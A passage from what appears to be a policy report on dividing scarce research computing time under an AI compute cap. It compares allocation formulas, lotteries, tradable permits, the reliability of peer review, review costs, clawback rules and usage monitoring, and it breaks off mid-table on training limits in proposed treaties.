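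One application in the published examples scored 4.8 and requested 230 core-years. The first step cut almost nothing because the score was so high. The second step exempted the first 100 core-years and cut the other 130 by 24 percent, or about 31, so the team received 199.

Request size matters more for a team with a middling score. At a score of 4.0, a team that requested 225 core-years received 158 (70 percent), while a team that requested 2,700 received 1,300 (48 percent).

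The next table compares the awards in four of the published examples with what EuroHPC's rule for its large calls would have produced. That rule gives full awards in rank order until the time runs out. Both methods divide the same 5,003 core-years.

| Score | Request (core-years) | Award by formula | Full awards in rank order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 4,320 | 2,792 | 4,320 |
| 4.0 | 2,700 | 1,300 | 0 |
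| 3.7 | 1,900 | 724 | 0 |
| 3.1 | 1,050 | 187 | 0 |

EuroHPC's rule would give the best project its full request and leave 683 core-years, too few for any of the others. The formula keeps all four teams working. It also reduces the harm from reviewers' mistakes. If a panel scores a project slightly too low, the team loses some of its hours, whereas under a strict cut-off it might lose them all. Teams usually run their most informative calculations first, so cutting the last third of a large request may do less harm than rejecting a small one.

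The formula doesn't account for projects that would be useless at half size. Applicants can also use it to calculate how much to exaggerate. The team that requested 230 core-years and received 199 could have got the full 230 by requesting 271.

### GPUs and the open pool

The Alliance does not use this formula for GPUs, the chips an AI quota would mostly cover. It considers the score along with the technical justification, earlier GPU use, research area and group size. That gives the people who make the awards more discretion, and a small group new to GPUs is at a disadvantage on two of the five factors.

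Such a group can at least build a record by using spare capacity. In Canada an allocation is a target share of a machine, and the scheduling software gives priority to groups that have recently used less than their share. When a group with an award has no jobs to run, its share passes to the open pool, and the software divides it equally among active users who have no award (Desjardins, *What exactly is a Resource Allocation Competition (RAC) Compute Award?*, 2025). A group that exceeds its share can keep running jobs, but has lower priority for a while.

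An agency could copy this arrangement if a cap limited the number of chips, because chip-hours left idle can't be used later. But if the cap limited total operations, and the country had more chips than it was allowed to run, the agency could save unused operations for later in the year. Giving them away would then take time from another project.

The competition's review criteria have also changed. In 2025 they included the project's scientific excellence. For the 2026 round, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada told reviewers in its *RAC application guide* to focus on what research a team would do and "not on why it is important". Methods, including the case for the amount requested, count for 70 percent of the score, and the team's management and computing skills count for the other 30 percent. This should help a competent researcher with an unfashionable question. But a score that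 largely ignores importance is a poor way to decide which projects deserve computing hours that companies have had to give up, so an agency running a science share would probably need to restore importance as a criterion.

Under the 2026 rules, an applicant without funding can explain how the team will manage without it, although reviewers expect very large requests to have funding. The applicant must be a faculty member at a Canadian institution, so a student needs a professor to apply on their behalf.

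At least one GPU award in that round was small. The livestock AI project described in A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026) received 558 core-years and 10 GPU units on the Narval cluster. Those GPU units equal two and a half A100s for a year. Since the minimum GPU request on any cluster is 25 units, the team probably got no more than 40 percent of what it asked for.

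### Small amounts on request: the ACCESS programme

NSF opened ACCESS in 2022 to share time on university supercomputers. It gives researchers credits, which they exchange for time on the machines of their choice. Researchers who want more credits have to provide more in their applications.

| Tier | Amount | Application | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Up to 400,000 credits | Short description | Eligibility check |
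| Discover | Up to 1.5 million credits | One page | Light review |
| Accelerate | Up to 3 million credits | Up to three pages | Merit review by a panel |
| Maximize | No fixed limit | Up to ten pages, twice a year | Full merit review |

Explore may be the best offer in any of these programmes for someone with an idea but no money. It requires no grant, and a graduate student can lead a project with an adviser's support, then use that work as evidence for a larger request. EuroHPC also reviews larger requests more closely, but ACCESS credits are not tied to one machine, so a researcher whose program runs badly on one computer can exchange the remaining credits for time on another.

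An agency can grant small awards with so little review only because most people never claim them. Canada had 5,843 faculty members on its national systems in January 2025. If each had been entitled to the competition's minimum GPU request of 25 units, together they could have claimed 146,000 units, more than seven times the total capacity. Dividing all the GPUs equally would have given each professor about 3.3 units, which is less than one A100. More people would probably claim under a cap, so an agency would have to set the entitlement according to the number of claimants, or reserve a fixed part of the science share for small awards and stop granting them when it ran out.

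Credits also need exchange rates between chips, and Canada explains how it sets its own. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling*, a chip's rating depends 40 percent on its speed in single-precision arithmetic, 40 percent on its speed in half-precision, and 20 percent on its memory. Half-precision numbers have fewer digits but are precise enough for most AI work. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory counts as 4 units and an H100 as 12.2, so one H100 counts as about three A100s, which is close to Barnett's rate of 16 A100s to 5 H100s.

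A single rate still affects users differently. The P100, an older chip, counts as 1 unit and the A100 as 4. The A100 is only about twice as fast in single precision, but about 30 times as fast in half precision. A scientist who needs single precision gets twice as much work from each unit by choosing the P100, while an AI researcher gets seven and a half times as much by choosing the A100. When both chips are available, this can be useful because it encourages each researcher to choose the chip that suits their work. If only A100s are left, the scientist who needs single precision spends units on half-precision speed that the project does not use.

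### Drawing lots among good proposals

In a partial lottery, experts reject the weak proposals, and some or all of the rest enter a draw. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas with potentially large benefits. Reviewers decide which proposals qualify without knowing who wrote them, and the council then picks among the qualifying proposals at random. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its panels cannot choose between proposals close to the funding line.

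Applicants seem to accept lotteries for some purposes. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed Explorer Grant applicants, and 63 percent of respondents thought random selection acceptable for these grants, but only 40 percent supported it for other kinds. Winners favored it more than losers, and only about two in five of those invited took part, so the true level of support may be lower. Most respondents said the lottery had not changed how they prepared their applications, which suggests that it saves applicants little work unless the funder also shortens the form.

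The British Academy began awarding its small research grants by lottery in 2022, and reported more applications and a more ethnically diverse group of winners. These results are encouraging for people whom panels tend to overlook, but funders have published little evidence on whether research funded this way is better or worse.

For computing time, the choice between a lottery and a formula depends largely on whether projects can shrink. Suppose ten equally good teams each want 100,000 GPU-hours and the agency has 310,000, or 31 percent of the total requested, as in Canada. A formula that cuts every request equally gives each team 31,000 hours. If each team needs the full amount to train one model, none can train the model it planned, whereas a lottery would let three teams do so. But if each team has ten separate experiments of 10,000 hours, the equal cut lets all ten teams run three each.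 A lottery would also allow 30 experiments, but only three teams would run them, and one team's seventh or eighth experiment may well add less knowledge than another team's first.

INCITE would be a natural place to try a lottery, since its awards go to projects that need a large machine. Drawing lots for its 75 awards in 2026 among the roughly 125 meritorious proposals would have given each about a 60 percent chance, if the winners' requests were of average size. INCITE could also award time directly to outstanding projects and draw lots for the rest.

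Awards of very different sizes complicate the draw. One team that wins 3 million node-hours can displace twenty that want 150,000 each, so the agency would probably need a separate draw for each size of award. Teams could also improve their odds by entering several versions of the same idea. Canada limits each professor to leading one research application at a time, and a lottery would need a similar limit that also covered close collaborators.

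A lottery among proposals that pass a quality check most helps researchers without money or connections, because a famous laboratory then has no better chance than they do. Passing the check may still be the hard part. If it includes scaling tests on a large machine, a lottery does nothing for someone who has never been able to run such tests. Applicants who lose the draw also get nothing, while a Canadian applicant with a modest score still gets some CPU time. An agency could reduce both problems by offering everyone a small amount of computing on request and drawing lots only for large awards.

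### Tradable allowances for running AI models

Panels, formulas and lotteries all leave an agency to decide who gets how much. Under a permit market, the agency sets the total and companies trade permits among themselves. This is attractive because nobody has to compare a protein model with a chatbot. A company that can easily use less computing sells its permits to one that cannot, and the government can see from the permit price how much the limit is costing.

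Bornstein and Bedi would give each large AI company free allowances every year, using a formula borrowed from carbon markets:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the number of operations the company performs. The benchmark is the power an efficient company would need per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but officials could raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish past violations.

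Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing, and the benchmark is one allowance per unit. Both receive 100 allowances. The more efficient company needs only 80 and can sell 20. The other needs 125, so even after buying 20 it is 5 short and must improve its efficiency or do less computing. Companies can also save unused allowances for later years. A country with a strict yearly limit could not allow this without restrictions.

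This formula would not keep a country within a fixed quota. If both companies doubled their output, they would eventually qualify for twice as many allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, but total allowances would fall only if the benchmark fell faster than output grew. To stay within a fixed quota, a government would also have to cut everyone's allowances by the same percentage.

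Their mathematical argument has a similar gap. In their model, a company chooses the amount of computing, x, that best balances performance against cost. Each operation costs a, and k describes how quickly extra computing improves performance. Without trading, the best amount is

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1)).

With trading, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at price b, so the best amount becomes

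x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to about 7. The result holds for any positive price, and a tax of the same size would have the same effect. But because the model takes the price as given, it shows only that companies would compute less, not that their total would stay under a limit.

The number of free allowances does not appear in the second equation either, so in this model, giving a company more of them makes it richer without changing how much computing it does. Free allowances are in effect a gift of money, and a government should think about who deserves it.

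Bornstein and Bedi apply their cap only to running models for consumers. They fear that limiting development as well would be unrealistic and would harm leading research. Running models also produces much of the industry's revenue and emissions. They estimate that OpenAI uses about 10^27 FLOP a year to answer prompts, close to what it takes to train a leading model. Their choice suits a scheme meant to save energy and help small firms, but not a compute cap meant to slow the growth of AI's abilities, because companies could go on training larger models.

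University researchers would gain less from the scheme than Bornstein and Bedi hope, because only companies above a certain level of computing would receive allowances. A small laboratory would benefit from being able to run and train its models without permission, but it would have no allowances to sell. Officials could not solve this with a generous assistance factor, because the factor is multiplied by output, and the laboratory's output would be zero.

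### Permits weighted by risk

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes capping training instead. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes and limit the total computing available for them in each period. Developers would need tradable permits, and random audits with rising penalties would discourage cheating.

The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on independent safety evaluations. For example, to carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 might need permits for only 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 might need permits for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The savings on permits would cover at least part of the cost of safety work, an incentive that neither a panel's ranking nor a lottery provides.

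The weighting also means the cap no longer limits actual computing. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, together they could perform 25 percent more operations than the cap. That may be acceptable for a national policy meant to reduce risk. A country with a treaty limit in FLOP would have to set multipliers that averaged at least 1, or count the unweighted operations separately.

Christoph acknowledges other difficulties, including how to define a high-stakes run and how to stop developers from splitting their work to stay below the threshold. Most university projects would be too small to need permits. The joint training runs that a science share might support could need them, however, because a run large enough to show how dangerous abilities emerge could also be large enough to count as high-stakes.

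Scientists would then have to compete with companies on price. Christoph argues that trading would direct computing to the "highest-value uses", but a market measures value by what buyers can pay. A researcher who wants to publish a safety method for everyone to use can't borrow against future sales to buy permits, as a company can, even if the research would benefit the public more.

A government could give scientists grants to buy permits. It might fund them from auction revenue, which Christoph suggests spending on audits, evaluation and public goods related to safety in countries that lack them. But if AI became more profitable, permit prices would rise and a fixed grant would buy less computing. Reserving a set amount of computing for science would protect researchers from that.

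The science share would need its own rule on trading, because a university short of money might sell its hours to an AI company, and each sale would shrink the share a little. But scientists could benefit from exchanging hours with one another, for instance when one team's data arrives late and another team is ready early. An agency could allow swaps within the science share and forbid sales to anyone outside it.

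## Whether review panels choose well, and at what cost

Lotteries and formulas appeal to people who doubt that experts can reliably rank good proposals. Supporters of merit review think that careful ranking gives scarce computing hours to the best science and is worth the months it takes. In a talk on allocation, White reported that computing centres that compared their methods between 2009 and 2011 named peer review the most effective. That was the opinion of people who run such competitions, and there is little data to test it.

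### Evidence from supercomputers

A direct test of whether panels choose well would compare reviewers' scores with what each project later produced. No published study appears to have done this for computing time, although the programmes hold the scores. Researchers have mostly compared computing hours with papers published.

Several of these studies concern XSEDE, the network of NSF-funded supercomputers that preceded ACCESS. Wang, von Laszewski and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Scientific Impact of XSEDE*, matched about 15,000 papers by XSEDE users to a large database and found that other researchers cited them 4.3 times as often as the average paper in the same fields. Reviewers' choices may explain some of the difference, but strong groups attract citations wherever they compute, and the study did not include the teams that reviewers had turned down. *Quantitative analysis of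 the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) describes similar evidence that universities with very large computers publish more and win more grants, though rich universities would probably do so anyway.

An earlier study bears on how to divide the hours. Wang, von Laszewski and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a Scientific Impact Measuring Framework for Large Computing Facilities*, plotted papers per unit of computing against the size of the award. Their fitted line implies that

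papers ∝ (computing time)^0.12,

so a project with twice the hours would publish only about 9 percent more papers. On that evidence an agency should make many small awards.

The result is weaker than it looks because it covers only 302 of more than 6,000 projects, a number that Wang and colleagues call too small. It also includes only projects whose users had recorded their publications. Small projects that produced nothing are therefore missing, which makes small awards look more productive than they were. *ALMA publication statistics* (2026), a study of a large radio telescope in Chile, avoids this problem by including projects that never published. In that study, citations per hour of observing time were roughly the same for short and long projects.

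Knepper and Börner (2016), in *Comparing the Consumption of CPU Hours with Scientific Output*, summarise earlier work on XSEDE in which project size had no strong link with publications or citations, although fields that used more time produced more. The records in their own study were poor, since 222 of the 2,882 publications that users reported turned out to be preparatory work done before the project's XSEDE time began.

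### How often reviewers agree

Without results to check scores against, researchers can still measure whether reviewers agree. Agreement doesn't prove a ranking is right, because reviewers may share a prejudice. But if two panels would choose very different winners, at least one is not picking the best proposals.

Telescopes provide the closest comparison, since astronomers also compete for free time on machines that few countries can afford. Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, studied nearly 15,000 proposals to the European Southern Observatory (ESO) and more than 140,000 grades that referees gave before their panels met. When one referee put a proposal in the top quarter, another referee on the panel did the same only about a third of the time, compared with a quarter by chance. Averaging the grades improves agreement, and two panels of six referees would agree on about 55 percent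 of the top quarter.

Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, examined more than 160,000 reviews from the ALMA telescope in Chile. Before any discussion, two reviewers ranked a pair of proposals in the same order 56 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In recent rounds, ten reviewers have ranked each proposal against nine others, and 26 percent of proposals received both a first-place and a last-place ranking. Random ranking would produce about 41 percent, so the reviewers share some idea of quality.

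Grant reviewers do about as well. For Australian Research Council grants, the reliability of a single reviewer's rating was about 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

These findings fit together. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 between two reviewers would produce both ESO's one-third overlap and ALMA's 56 percent. The same assumption shows what more reviewers would achieve. If k people review each proposal and any two of them correlate at r, the average scores of two separate panels correlate at

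R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.2, a second panel would repeat this proportion of the first panel's choices:

| Reviewers per proposal | Correlation between panels (R) | Same choices when a quarter win | Same choices when half win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 33% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 44% | 64% |
| 6 | 0.60 | 54% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 61% | 75% |
| Random choice | 0 | 25% | 50% |

Going from one reviewer to six helps a good deal, while going from six to ten helps much less.

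An experiment with AI papers had a similar result. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Patat found ESO's figures consistent with this. A repeat in 2021 found about as much disagreement. Reviewers also seem to be better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. When the organisers checked citations seven years after the first experiment, reviewers' scores did not predict which accepted papers would be cited most, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations.

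Reviewers agree more after discussion. At ALMA, members of the same panel put 63 to 71 percent of proposal pairs in the same order after they had met. But they may have persuaded each other during two days of argument, and a second panel might have reached a different ranking.

### What carries over to computing

ALMA receives requests for more than seven times the hours it has, whereas INCITE receives requests for about twice what it has. That helps INCITE, because panels agree more often when half of the proposals win than when few do. In the 2026 round, 56 of 122 new proposals succeeded. If six people had read each proposal and agreed no better than telescope referees, a second panel making 56 awards would have chosen about 38 of the same teams.

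Most of those 18 would probably be close calls between similar proposals, so science would lose less than if the proposals differed widely in quality. That similarity also makes the choice hard. INCITE's reviewers found 88 percent of proposals meritorious, and measured agreement tends to fall when nearly all proposals are good and differ little in quality. INCITE nevertheless asks reviewers how likely each project is to make a high-impact advance, a kind of prediction the NeurIPS reviewers could not make among good papers.

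Technical review should be more reliable. Two engineers can use the same scaling test to check whether a program slows down on 2,000 nodes, even if they disagree about whether neutron stars matter. The telescope figures provide little evidence about technical review, so computing panels may be more consistent overall than telescope panels.

Reviewers of computing proposals can also recommend a smaller award when they are unsure. The Department of Energy's *2020 ALCC Review Questions* ask what a team could achieve with fewer hours, and ACCESS lets reviewers recommend part of a request. As with Canada's formula, a team with an unlucky score then loses some of its hours instead of all of them.

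Reviewers of proposals for the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes do not see applicants' names. According to Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024), students led 12 percent of successful James Webb proposals in one year with names hidden, compared with 1 or 2 percent before. INCITE cannot easily copy this improvement, because it asks reviewers to judge the team.

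Panels may also dislike big requests. During Hubble's first eight rounds, reviewers approved only five programmes of more than 100 orbits, which received 4.4 percent of the time open to general competition. Reid (2015) concluded that committees left to themselves favour proposals that use fewer resources, and Hubble has since given large programmes their own allocation. An agency that wanted one or two large training runs a year from its science share should therefore set aside compute for them before the panel meets, or the panel may give it to many smaller projects.

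### What review costs in labour

The most recent evidence on labour comes from Britain. For *FAIR-Compute* (2026), Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues interviewed people at seven organisations that run or fund research computing, surveyed ten more, and simulated how scheduling rules affect users. British computing centres could not release job records on workable terms, so the simulations used data from a Purdue University cluster in the United States. The simulations concern the job queue, and the findings on review rest mainly on the interviews.

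Operators said allocation reviews took about 60 to 100 person-hours, but it is unclear whether that covers a whole round or a single application. DiRAC, which serves theoretical physicists and astronomers, assesses about 67 applications a round and judges scientific merit and the computing request separately. For a round of that size, the first reading gives a modest 1 to 1.5 person-hours per application, while the second gives 4,000 to 6,700 person-hours for the round. The first seems more likely, but the difference is large enough that an agency should measure the hours itself before copying the process.

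Zachariadis and colleagues conclude that manual review limits the growth of these services more than hardware does. That is plausible for small requests, where an hour of an expert's time is worth a noticeable fraction of the award. It is less convincing for large ones, because faster review would not create more node-hours on Frontier, and under a cap the law would fix the supply.

A rough calculation for INCITE supports this. If each of its 109 reviewers spent a full 40-hour week on the 2026 round, the total would be about 4,400 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $440,000, less than the value of one average award. Applicants probably spend more time than reviewers. If each of the 142 teams spent only two weeks of one person's time on its proposal, the total would be over 11,000 hours, about half of it on proposals that won nothing.

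A reviewer's workload can still be heavy enough to harm the result. *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) describes how ESO sent Merrifield 113 proposals to assess in three weeks. At 20 minutes each, that was a full working week on top of a normal job, and Merrifield doubted that anyone could grade the first and the last by the same standard. In one round in 2024, ACCESS received 91 requests in its largest category, from 58 investigators. XSEDE's allocation policy told review committees to pursue scientific impact while respecting reviewers' time.

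### How long applicants wait

The table lists the programmes' own targets, except for ALMA and the typical ACCESS project, where the times are what applicants experienced.

| Programme or route | Main basis of decision | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC playground | Technical check | 2 working days |
| EuroHPC fast lane | Technical check | 4 working days |
| EuroHPC large-scale industrial AI | Expert group | 10 working days |
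| ACCESS, typical project | Mostly light review | Under 2 weeks, including first use |
| NAIRR pilot, start-up | Short request | 2 weeks |
| EuroHPC AI for science | Experts, then order of arrival | 1 month |
| ACCESS Maximize | Full merit review | Panel meets 1 to 2 months after deadline |
| NAIRR pilot, research | At least two reviewers | Up to 3 months |
| ALMA, 2021 | Review by other applicants | 3.5 months |
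| ALCC | Experts, then officials | 4 months |
| EuroHPC regular | Experts rank all proposals | 4 months |
| INCITE | Experts rank, managers decide | 5 months |
| EuroHPC extreme scale | Experts rank all proposals | 6 months |

The figure for small projects comes from ACCESS. ACCESS closed applications for its largest requests on 31 January 2025 and scheduled the review meeting for March (ACCESS 2024).

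Reading proposals takes up only part of the wait for results. At ALMA in 2021, 107 days passed between the deadline and the results. The observatory spent the first 15 days assigning proposals, reviewers had the next 40, and the remaining 52 went on merging the rankings, building the schedule and other work. A programme that replaced its panels with a lottery might save less time than expected unless it also simplified the steps before and after review.

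INCITE's five-month wait for a decision matters more in AI than in most sciences. At the growth rate that Allen and Taufer reported, the computing used for notable AI models doubles in about that time, so a proposal to study the newest models could be out of date before the team gets access. Climate researchers lose much less by waiting. An agency could therefore give AI projects more frequent deadlines and keep the yearly competition for fields that change slowly.

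### Asking applicants to review each other

Distributed review spreads the work by requiring applicants to review each other's proposals. Merrifield and Saari proposed that each applicant rank a small set of rival proposals, and that anyone who didn't would have their own proposal rejected. Software combines these rankings into one overall ranking. In a set of ten, the top proposal gets nine points, the next gets eight, and the last gets none. A proposal that five reviewers ranked first and five others ranked fifth would score 70 of a possible 90 points.

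Applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals. To counter this, Merrifield and Saari proposed moving applicants a few places up the list if their rankings came close to the consensus. In their simulation, the method still worked reasonably well when 10 percent of reviewers ranked at random and 5 percent deliberately reversed the order. But Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues point out in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) that the reward could also penalize an honest reviewer who saw merit in an unusual idea. ALMA did not adopt the reward.

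ALMA first used distributed review on a large scale in 2021, when over 1,000 reviewers assessed 1,497 proposals in sets of ten. Reviewers returned 99.7 percent of the sets on time, and the observatory rejected only one proposal because its reviewer never submitted their reviews. Since 2022 it has used the method for everything except the largest programmes, which make up about 2 percent of proposals.

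Reviewers in the distributed system rank proposals about as consistently as members of the old panels did before they met. Carpenter and Corvillón found that the typical spread in reviewers' ranks for a proposal was 2.63 places under distributed review, 2.59 for panels before discussion and 2.40 afterwards. Losing the discussion therefore makes the rankings slightly less consistent. The top-ranked proposals covered as wide a range of topics as before. However, ALMA began hiding applicants' names when it adopted distributed review, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

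ESO ran a cleaner trial, in which 172 volunteers reviewed each other's proposals while the regular panels judged the same ones. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, found that groups of three volunteers agreed with each other on about 40 percent of the top quarter of proposals, the same as groups of three panel members. But the volunteers knew that their rankings would not affect who got telescope time, so the trial could not show whether people cheat when their rankings do.

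Many astronomers remain unhappy, and critics told Physics Today that nobody corrects a reviewer's misunderstanding, that students may judge senior scientists' work, and that reviewers may want time on the same instrument. ALMA's data offer little support for the complaint about students, since applicants rated students' comments about as highly as senior researchers'. Other reviewers judged about one review in ten to be poor.

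Distributed review would suit some computing programmes better than others. ALMA's applicants are all astronomers, and there are enough of them to match each proposal with people who know the subject. INCITE has about 140 proposals spread from fusion to medicine, so a chemist might have to rank cosmology proposals. The NAIRR pilot is a better candidate because its applicants work with AI and their proposals are only three pages long. AI researchers also already review each other's conference papers. A science share could use distributed review for mid-sized AI projects and keep panels for the largest awards, as ALMA does. Staff would still have to do the technical review, and companies might refuse to show their plans to competitors.

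### Whether AI-written proposals could swamp reviewers

The time it took to write a proposal used to limit how many a researcher could submit, but AI has removed much of that limit. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, restricted each lead researcher to six applications a year because some had submitted so many that it feared they would strain its review system. It also said it would not consider applications that AI had largely written. In October 2026 arXiv, a server where scientists post papers, limited each submitter to two papers a month because of AI. Submissions still rose that month to a record of about 42,000.

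The second case suggests that a limit on proposals per person does not limit the total when AI also lets more people write them. A science share would have the same problem, because if access to computing depended on winning an award, every AI researcher in the country would have a reason to apply.

Supercomputing programmes saw no surge in proposals in their latest published rounds. INCITE received slightly fewer for 2026 than for 2025. Proposals to the ALMA telescope also fell, from 1,654 in 2024 to 1,595 in 2025. These figures offer little reassurance, because the deadlines were more than a year ago, when AI was much less capable. INCITE is also somewhat better protected than NIH because its applicants need test results from a real machine. Programmes with short application forms and no such requirement, such as Britain's AI Research Resource and the NAIRR pilot, are more exposed.

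More submissions also make review worse, and worse review leads to still more submissions. Merrifield and Saari warned that applicants who see a large element of luck will "buy more lottery tickets". Distributed review discourages this because someone who submits three proposals has to review three sets of other applicants' proposals. Kerzendorf and colleagues list this workload as a practical limit on volume. The limit works only while people do the reviewing themselves, and an applicant who lets AI write the proposal may well let it write the reviews.

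An agency would do better to limit what applicants can gain from extra proposals. It could allow one live request per research group, much like Canada's limit of one per professor. It could also ask groups to complete a small experiment before making any large request. AI can help with that experiment too, but the computing it uses would come out of the group's small allocation.

### A test with random awards

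Programmes could test whether their rankings are worth the effort without putting much science at risk. The easiest step is to send a tenth of each round's proposals to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's scores. That would show within one round how many awards depend on which reviewers are on the panel.

A random draw could then test whether the scores predict what projects achieve. Suppose INCITE took the 40 new proposals closest to its cut line, 20 above and 20 below, and drew lots to give 20 of them time. Several years later, experts who did not know the original scores would judge what all 40 teams had achieved. Comparing winners of the draw with losers would show how much the computing time contributed, and comparing high-scoring with low-scoring winners would show whether reviewers had picked out the better projects.

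Alison Hatt, a consultant who interviewed a dozen facility representatives, recommended drawing lots among middle-ranked proposals. Physics Today reported in 2024 that facilities were considering the idea but had not adopted it. If a programme split twenty winners a year into two groups of ten, a test on one year's results could detect only a very large difference. Even after five years, it could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation, so several programmes would need to pool their results. They should also draw from a wide band of scores, because proposals right next to the cut line score too nearly the same to offer much to compare.

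If winning projects with low review scores did as well as those with high scores, an agency could check proposals for basic quality, then draw lots, and save everyone months. Clearly better results from the high-scoring projects would justify the long competition for large awards and give applicants rejected under a cap a better reason to accept the decision.

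## Whether existing monitoring could keep research within a compute cap

A review panel may not know how a project it selects will use its computing time. Under a cap, someone would have to show that the country's researchers had stayed within the limit. Computing centres know almost exactly how long each project occupied their machines, but much less about what its programs did, which most proposed limits on AI depend on.

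### What computing centres check now

Scheduling software records which project ran each job, how many nodes it held and for how long, and deducts the node-hours from the project's allocation. An agency that only wanted to limit researchers to a fixed number of node-hours could do so with these records.

The other checks are user agreements, periodic reports and yearly milestone reviews, and they rely mainly on what teams report about their own work. They show whether the science is progressing, but not what each job was for. A reviewer who reads that a simulation is finished has little reason to ask what other programs the team ran.

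Operators in Britain told Zachariadis and colleagues that they "don't measure enough or anything now". The study concludes that the country's systems cannot show whether researchers use their time productively, or for the purpose they were granted it for. It recommends that every centre record the same facts about each job, including the resources requested and used, the account, the queue and whether the job finished. It estimates that this would cost about £140,000.

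Such records would help a quota agency add up hours across many machines. But the recommended list has no entry for whether a job trained an AI model or simulated a star, so the agency would have to add one and find a way to check it.

### Over-requesting

Researchers can overstate their needs when they apply for an allocation, because they expect cuts. They can also request too much time when they submit a job, because the system stops any program that exceeds its time limit and the team loses the work. One scientist told Chen and colleagues about requesting an hour for simulations that usually took 20 minutes, because some had taken 45. An earlier analysis of jobs at NERSC had found that 60 percent needed only half the time requested.

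Padding a job's time limit does fairly little harm to a quota. NERSC counted the time a job ran against a team's allocation, so a 20-minute job used 20 minutes even if the team had requested an hour. Padding mainly makes the queue less efficient, because the scheduler has to set aside time that the job probably won't need.

An inflated allocation is worse, because it can keep hours from other teams for months. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* shows how poorly awards can match needs. On 1 April 2024, 27 percent of projects were on pace to use at least 90 percent of their GPU award by the end of the year, another 7 percent had already used that much, and the remaining two-thirds were behind. By October, about a third were still behind, while almost a quarter had nearly run out. Some of the slow teams had probably asked for too much, but others may have been waiting for data or fixing software.

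### Taking back unused hours

Several programmes now move hours from slow projects to busy ones on fixed dates. The table combines the ALCC rules in ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information* with the INCITE rules in ALCF's *Pullback Policy*.

| Programme | Date | Share of award used | Share of unused hours taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCC | 1 November 2026 | Under 10% | 25% |
| ALCC | 1 November 2026 | 10% to 25% | 15% |
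| ALCC | 1 March 2027 | Under 25% | 50% |
| ALCC | 1 March 2027 | 25% to 50% | 25% |
| INCITE at Argonne | 1 May | Under 10% | Up to 30% |
| INCITE at Argonne | 1 May | 10% to 15% | Up to 15% |
| INCITE at Argonne | 1 September | Under 10% | Up to 75% |
| INCITE at Argonne | 1 September | 10% to 33% | Up to 50% |
| INCITE at Argonne | 1 September | 33% to 50% | Up to 33% |

Suppose an ALCC project has 600,000 node-hours and has used 50,000, or 8 percent, by 1 November. ALCC then takes a quarter of the remaining 550,000, or 137,500. If the team uses another 50,000 by 1 March, it is still below 25 percent and loses half of what is left, about 181,000. The two cuts together take more than half of the original award. ALCC warns teams two weeks before each date, and they can ask for an exemption. Argonne treats its percentages as maximums and discusses each case with the team.

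DiRAC, the British service for physicists and astronomers, makes unused credits expire every quarter. Its staff also review any small project that uses less than 50 percent of its award and any large project that uses less than 80 percent. The higher threshold for large projects is reasonable, because 25 percent of a large award could supply several small projects.

These rules would suit a quota that expires at the end of the year. ALCC's second date leaves four months for other teams to use the recovered hours. But deadlines reward teams for using hours, whether or not they use them well. A team that has used 9 percent of its hours by late October has a reason to run whatever it has ready. An agency could reduce this waste by letting teams return hours early without hurting their next application. Zachariadis and colleagues also want centres to compare what teams requested with what they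 used, and to consider persistent over-requesting when making later awards. They recommend gradual penalties, a right of appeal and a grace period for newcomers, who often can't estimate their needs.

### Time held and useful work

A team can use its whole allocation and still leave many processors idle. Zachariadis and colleagues distinguish occupancy, the capacity a job reserves, from utilisation, the capacity that does useful work. Almost every centre charges for occupancy. Scientists at NERSC described jobs that spent at least an hour loading software before any analysis began, because thousands of nodes were reading the same files at once. A job that held 4,000 nodes for that hour would have been charged 4,000 node-hours for loading alone. Interactive sessions also hold idle processors while the researcher thinks.

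Zachariadis and colleagues propose that centres publish utilisation divided by occupancy. A low figure would show that a centre could get more science from the same machine, which would matter more if a cap prevented it from buying another. Centres would still need some evidence of results alongside this measure, because a processor can be fully used on a calculation with no scientific value.

Charging by occupancy has one advantage for an agency enforcing a cap. If the agency assumes that every node runs at top speed for as long as a job holds it, it will never underestimate the number of operations. It will overestimate the number, though, and so charge researchers for operations they did not perform.

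### Training limits in proposed treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four limit the size of training runs. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Three of them also regulate hardware by its speed.

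| Proposal | Bans training above (FLOP) | Licenses or monitors training above (FLOP) | Bans hardware faster than (FLOP/s) | Licenses or monitors hardware faster than (FLOP/s) |
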